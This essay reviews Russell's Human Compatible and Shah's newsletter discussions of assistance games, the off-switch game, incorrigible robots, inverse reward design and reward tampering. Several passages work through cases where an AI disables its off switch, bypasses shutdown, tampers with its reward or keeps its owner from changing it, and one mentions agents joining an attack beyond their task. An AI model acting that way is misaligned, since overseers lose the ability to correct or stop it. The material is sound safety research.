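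Shah next argued that choosing the right objective wouldn't by itself make AI safe, even with one human and one robot. He cited the problem of inner alignment, which is whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on or some other one. Suppose designers correctly reward a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning dirty rooms, but train it only in homes where people leave the lights on in dirty rooms. The robot may learn to look for lit rooms instead, which will work until someone leaves a clean room lit and a dirty one dark. Shah also mentioned robustness, which means working properly in unfamiliar situations, and transparency, which means people can understand what the system is doing. Other CHAI students were working on both.

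Russell has since supplied some good evidence for this criticism. In his testimony, he warned that language models "may be forming their own objectives" and that nobody could discover what those objectives were. People write to persuade, to sell things or to find a spouse, and a network that imitates their writing may pick up those goals. His example was a Microsoft chatbot that spent pages telling a journalist to leave his wife for it. One strange conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot had a lasting goal, and Russell thought the goals would switch on and off with the conversation. His evidence on robustness is stronger. His research group found that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style. The programs failed even though winning at Go is about as clear as an objective can be.

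Shah also thought it would be extremely hard to build a fully correct model of how behaviour reflects preferences. The model might not need to be fully correct, since a machine that is unsure what people want should let them shut it down and fix its mistakes, but it wasn't obvious to him that this would be enough. The Go example suggests one reason for doubt. A machine that thought Lee wanted to lose would help him lose, and it would interpret any complaint from him with the same faulty model. With Russell's assumption about obvious choices, the machine would catch this error, because Lee takes an easy win when he sees one. But people rarely face an obvious choice about, say, how much comfort to give up for those born in 200 years, so a machine could be wrong about that for a long time before anyone noticed.

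Shah had more disagreements about the case of many humans, but attributed them to how little research there was. He accepted that laws might not restrain one person who suddenly got a superintelligent AI, but thought that if everyone had one, the way people already penalise each other for breaking social norms might scale up. For example, Ivan's AI could find out why he was late, and Harriet's friends would hear about it. Shah thought the outcome would depend on whether AI does more to help people break norms or to help others catch and punish them. It would presumably also depend on Ivan having an AI about as good as Harriet's.

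### Mitchell's objection and the book's reception

Three weeks after the book came out, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticized its basic picture of intelligence in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019). She cited Russell's example of a superintelligent climate system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating humans, and argued that no machine could be that intelligent and have so little common sense. In people, she argued, intelligence is tied to emotions, desires and social judgment. She expected a generally intelligent machine to develop its objectives along with these other qualities by living in human society, so nobody would simply "insert" them. She admitted that she couldn't prove this.

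Russell replied in a podcast debate with Mitchell, which CHAI announced in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). According to a listener's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, he said that a powerful system could have beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to specify what is good in a single objective. The listener thought the two were using "intelligent" in different senses. Russell meant the ability to steer the future towards many goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful. A commenter added that a machine might understand exactly what people meant and not change its own goals to match, just as grown children can know what their parents wanted for them and choose something else.

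That seems right, and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for it, because agents took part while recognising that the attack was outside their task. Mitchell also expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries", which now looks much too long. But she was right that designers wouldn't simply insert objectives. Shah's worry about inner alignment starts from nearly the same observation, but he saw no guarantee that the objectives that develop in a machine would come with good sense, as Mitchell expected.

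David Leslie, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, also disliked Russell's treatment of intelligence, calling it "dizzyingly inconsistent". He still considered the book a major stride in AI studies, according to the excerpt on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. Shah's summary also reached a wider audience when Wiblin used a version "largely cribbed from Rohin Shah" to introduce his interview with Russell, leaving the counterarguments for the conversation itself.

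### What Russell has said since

Russell soon repeated his criticism in the fourth edition of his textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, where he and Peter Norvig wrote that there is good reason to think the standard model is inadequate, and that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Russell (2022) made the same proposal in *If We Succeed* and predicted that the standard model would become "progressively untenable" in real-world use. *Human Compatible* was reissued in the UK on 28 September 2023 with a new afterword (CHAI, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023*, 2023).

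His views on regulation have changed more. In 2019 he told the Future of Life Institute that safety rules for AI were a good idea, but he didn't yet know what they should contain. Stopping AI development altogether didn't feel possible to him, though he thought a catastrophe might change people's minds. By his 2023 testimony, he wanted basic safety requirements and regulators who would remove systems that violated them from the market. In January 2026, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he set out a demand that nobody build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people in all areas, until there is a clear way to make it safe that convinces scientists and has broad public acceptance. He said companies must prove that their systems are safe, but conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. The next month he warned that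 technology executives were playing Russian roulette and risking human extinction, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*.

In a podcast that same month, Russell said AGI was still several breakthroughs away and called the current approach "fundamentally impoverished", according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026). Trained networks have kept improving quickly since then, so this view is harder to defend now than it was in 2019. His case for regulation doesn't depend on that view. If he is wrong about the breakthroughs, there is less time to replace the standard model, and the first machines more intelligent than people will probably be black boxes, which his book covered in one paragraph.

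## The research papers the issues explained

After the book, issue #69 covered several of the papers behind Russell's proposal, along with two critiques of it.

### Assistance games

Russell and three Berkeley colleagues had put the proposal into mathematical form three years before the book. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game in which a human and a robot are both scored by the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. Researchers now call this kind of game an assistance game.

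Rohin Shah explained how the game encodes the book's three principles. Because the players share the human's reward, the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. If the human likes coffee, the robot is rewarded when the human drinks coffee, not when the robot does. Because only the human knows the reward, the robot starts out uncertain and assigns a probability to each reward function the human might have. It then learns from what the human does, assuming that people choose actions that serve their real reward.

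In earlier work on learning preferences, a robot watched a person who acted as if the robot weren't there. In an assistance game, the person can also teach the robot. Someone who wants the bedrooms cleaned first might walk past a dirty kitchen and start on a bedroom, which would waste time if they were alone but shows a watching robot their priorities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best way to act alone can be a poor strategy in the game. They also showed that finding the best pair of strategies for the person and the robot amounts to solving an MDP in which part of the state, the human's reward, is hidden from the robot.

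### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has an action in mind and moves first. It can act immediately, shut itself down, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and the robot believes it is worth +10 with probability p, which is at least one half. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human always chooses correctly, the result is worth 10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, or 10p on average. That is better than acting by 10(1 − p), so the robot should wait unless it is certain the action is good. It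 has no reason to disable the switch, because this human presses it only when the action would do harm.

People make mistakes. Here e is the chance that the human makes the wrong choice (in the coffee example it was the chance of being switched off at all). Waiting then earns 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e. This is more than acting earns only if e is less than 1 − p.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Acting earns | Waiting earns, human never wrong | Waiting earns, human wrong 10% of the time | Robot's choice if the human is wrong 10% of the time |
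|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Act |

A robot that is 60% sure will defer to a person who is wrong up to 40% of the time. At 95%, it defers only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. The certain robot in the last row won't defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. If the action is really worth −10, the human loses 10. If the robot had waited, the human would have lost only 1 on average, because nine times out of ten the human would have stopped it.

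Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also modeled a fallible human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They didn't think a robot should always defer, though. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

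Uncertainty about the reward gives the robot a reason to allow shutdown only if the robot can learn more about the reward. Otherwise it might as well use the average, so a robot that is 60% sure the action is good would treat it as worth 2 and go ahead. A person's decision to press the off switch is evidence that the action is bad. A lightning strike that shut the robot down would not be evidence of this, so the robot would have good reason to guard against lightning.

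The result also assumes that the human knows enough to judge the plan. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. Suppose the human allows the code on 2.0 and blocks it on 1.0. Those decisions are right if the code works on 2.0, but both are wrong if it works only on 1.0, so an assistant with 1.0 code does better not to ask. This can happen even when both the human and the assistant are rational.

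Shah broadly agreed with the original paper but pointed out that a real game doesn't end after one choice. A robot that is fairly sure doing nothing is harmless might disable its switch, do nothing, and watch the human until it understood why the human had wanted to shut it down. Then it could be useful instead of being stuck at zero. Shah didn't think this was great, but he considered it "hardly a catastrophic outcome". He thought a really bad outcome required the robot to become confident in the wrong reward.

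### Robots that are confidently wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through an example in which a programming error makes a robot ignore its user's recommendation. A risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot believes that the users who would lose 50 would gain 54. It therefore calculates that the risky action is always worth at least 2, and takes it whatever the user recommends. One time in twenty, a faulty robot meets a user who loses 50. These cases lower the average value by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

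Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If programmers hard-code obedience, the user can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. This earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can. Carey also considered giving the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would otherwise expect to earn. The robot would then avoid the switch for even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

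None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey objected that people need a shutdown button precisely when everything else has failed, so it would be better if the button depended on one small, verified piece of software. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It proves that an agent maximising a single reward can't always meet five standard conditions for accepting correction, and proposes several separate rewards in strict order, with safety ahead of the task.

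Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, raised a long-run objection he called the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that keeps learning eventually learns all it can about the reward. It then maximises the average of the rewards it still considers possible. This amounts to having a fixed objective again, so the robot has the same reason to disable its switch. In the off-switch example, the robot defers less as it becomes more certain, and by the time it is 99.9% sure, it defers only to people who are wrong less than once in a thousand decisions.

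Shah replied that this is a problem only if the robot's beliefs are wrong. A robot that has correctly learned everything there is to learn should know that people don't like to be killed. He thought both critiques would be worrying if nobody could give the robot even reasonable starting beliefs, but he considered that quite a strong claim. His reply seems right about a well-informed robot, but it doesn't answer Carey's complaint, because nobody can tell from the robot's confidence whether it is well informed.

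Russell answered in the book that a machine should never assign any hypothesis zero probability. Carey's faulty robot had ruled out the truth, so no order could correct it. If it had instead given the truth a one-in-a-million chance, and each order to stop was a hundred times more likely under the truth than under its mistaken hypothesis, three independent orders would have brought the odds to about even. A fourth would have made the truth about a hundred times more likely than the mistake. This works only if the robot receives the orders before it does the damage.

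No machine can consider every hypothesis at once, so Russell suggested a prior (a set of starting beliefs) that expands. The machine begins with simple hypotheses about what people want and adds more complicated ones when the simple ones explain people's behaviour badly. Shah thought this could work in principle, but he worried that the computation might not be feasible in practice, and he didn't see how the approach would handle preferences that change over time. Russell wanted more research on both problems.

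A commenter on the issue worried instead that a machine might predict people well using a strange model of the world, in which "human" and "killed" aren't natural categories, and derive harmful values from it. Another commenter counted this as a wrong belief about the reward. The first was wary of calling a model "wrong" when its predictions are all correct, because that suggests more data would fix the problem. This is a good objection to the expanding prior in particular, because the machine looks for new hypotheses when its old ones predict badly, and the strange model always predicts well.

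### Inverse reward design

People also give machines information by writing reward functions, which engineers usually treat as definitive statements of what the machine should do. Shah explained inverse reward design, a method from another paper by Hadfield-Menell's group, which treats reward functions as evidence of what the designers want. Designers usually arrive at a reward function by trial and error, keeping one that produces good behaviour where they test it. The function is therefore informative about those situations but may mean little in others.

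Suppose designers train a robot to collect gold in a world of dirt and grass, then send it somewhere with lava. Their reward function gives lava a value of zero. But they never tested the robot near lava, so any other value would have produced the same behaviour, and they would have had no reason to change the zero. The robot should therefore treat the value of lava as unknown.

Uncertainty about the value of lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −100, 0 or +100, and a shortcut across the lava saves one point's worth of time. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the shortcut. The robot in the paper avoided lava because it was also risk-averse, giving extra weight to the bad possibilities.

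Shah really liked the paper and credited it with making him think about how much information a reward function contains. He also noted that the robot's caution would make it avoid even a pot of gold if it had never seen one in training. It needs a safe way to explore, or another source of information, to find out which unfamiliar things are good.

### Issue #70: people who are still learning what they like

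An assistance game assumes that the human knows the reward, but people don't always know their own preferences. Russell, for example, didn't know whether he would like durian. Issue #70, *Agents that help humans who are still learning about their own preferences* (Shah, 2019), led with a paper about this problem. A contributor who signed as Asya wrote the summary and the opinion, and Shah didn't add an opinion.

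*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) builds on a standard puzzle in which a player faces a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts. The player has to divide the pulls between trying new arms and using the best one so far. In the assisted version, the human requests an arm each round, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The robot sees the requests, but only the human sees the payouts.

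Chan and colleagues proved that if the human most often asks for the arm with the best average so far, a suitable robot can still ensure that the pair eventually chooses the best arm almost every time. The robot makes the human try each arm less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm the human has requested most.

In their main theorem, Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can get stuck on a worse option for good if it assumes people already know what they like and always chooses the option they request most often. Suppose someone would enjoy durian more than apples on average, but their first durian is a bad one, so they ask for apples. The robot takes the requests as proof of a preference and serves only apples, so the person never tries durian again and never learns that they would like it more.

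In the experiment, simulated people with five different ways of learning played 50 rounds with four arms, and a neural network learned to assist each of them. One simulated player stayed with an arm after a win and switched at random after a loss. This is a poor way to play alone, but each request shows the robot whether the last pull paid out. With help, this player fell 3.5 points short of what always pulling the best arm would have earned, compared with 3.2 points for the best learner without help. When the robot assumed that the player already knew the best arm, the shortfall doubled, and for four of the five learners, help based on this assumption was worse than no help.

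Asya found it unrealistic to assume that people act optimally and called the paper an insightful first step. Asya agreed with Chan and colleagues that researchers should study how people really learn, but was unsure how far the findings would generalise. This caution seems right, because none of the five learners was a model built from human data.

The same issue has since come up with AI agents that carry out tasks for users. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that agents typically treat the user as an expert who knows what they want, and ask clarifying questions when a task is vague. They consider this assumption unrealistic and think agents should also help users construct their preferences. Asking someone about durian is little use if they have never eaten it. But an agent that helps people form preferences can also steer them, which was Russell's complaint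 about social media.

### Solving bigger games

Later in issue #70, Shah called assistance games "intractable to solve optimally" while discussing a paper he had co-written about AI partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Agents trained with copies of themselves relied on their partners playing the same way, and they coordinated badly with people. Agents trained to play with humans did much better. A useful assistant therefore needs a decent model of the person as well as a lot of computation.

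Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, made progress on both in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, but it can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A correct block earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed, mostly because it learned early in training that placing blocks tends to lose points, so it built almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its network predicts the finished house, another predicts what the person will do next, and during training the system uses those predictions to search through possible moves, much as AlphaGo did. Laidlaw and colleagues modeled the person by combining imitation of five real players with planning. Models that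 assumed people play almost perfectly predicted their actions poorly.

Working with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

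This is good evidence against the strongest form of Shah's doubt about computation. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the designers knew the exact form of the reward and only the plan was unknown, so Carey's kind of error couldn't arise. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. They suggest training language models much as they trained the assistant, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the task. If the judge's standards were mistaken, Carey's kind of error would arise again.

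In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the human and the assistant together earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless two classes of computational problem are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee is a small step towards the theorem Russell hoped for in his book, although it requires the human, as well as the assistant, to follow a prescribed algorithm.

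It also bears on Shah's doubt about changing preferences. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, as they do in Russell's social media example.

### Issue #71: reward tampering

The papers discussed so far concern robots that have to work out what people want. Issue #71 led with *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, in which Everitt, Kumar and Hutter proposed a way to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function.

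Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has ten steps to clean five dirty rooms and earns one point for each room. It can also spend a step editing its reward function so that every later step earns 100 points. An ordinary agent picks the plan with the highest total reward it expects to receive. Cleaning gives 5 and editing gives 900, so it edits. Everitt and colleagues' agent also predicts what each plan will lead to, but scores the results with its current reward function. The editing plan scores 0 because it leaves every room dirty, so the robot cleans.

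The difficulty comes when the owner wants to change the reward function, for example so that the robot stops after two rooms. If the robot accounts for how this will affect its behaviour, it predicts two clean rooms if the owner succeeds and five if the owner fails. Five rooms score higher under its current function, so, like the coffee robot faced with LeCun's updates, it has a reason to keep the owner away from the settings. Another version of the agent ignores the effect on its later behaviour. It expects five clean rooms either way and has no reason to interfere, but its plan relies on a false prediction.

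Flo, the contributor who summarised the post, doubted that the solution was feasible, because the agent needs to know in detail what rewards it would get in situations that haven't happened. Flo also expected the line between changing the reward function and changing the world to be very fuzzy in real problems. Shah agreed and gave an example from the post, which used a small world inspired by Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. Everitt and colleagues counted moving the word "Reward" to make rocks rewarding as tampering, but Shah, who knew the game, would have called it a perfectly legitimate way to play. Someone therefore has to decide what belongs to the reward function before the method can protect it.

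Shah later worked on a method that doesn't need this line (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It trains agents to consider only the immediate reward for each step, which includes an overseer's approval to account for long-term considerations. An agent then gains nothing from a first step whose only benefit is making cheating possible later. In tests that included small worlds where an agent could tamper with a sensor, the method prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, even when the overseer couldn't detect the cheating. Such an agent will probably also miss good long plans if the overseer doesn't see the point of the first step.
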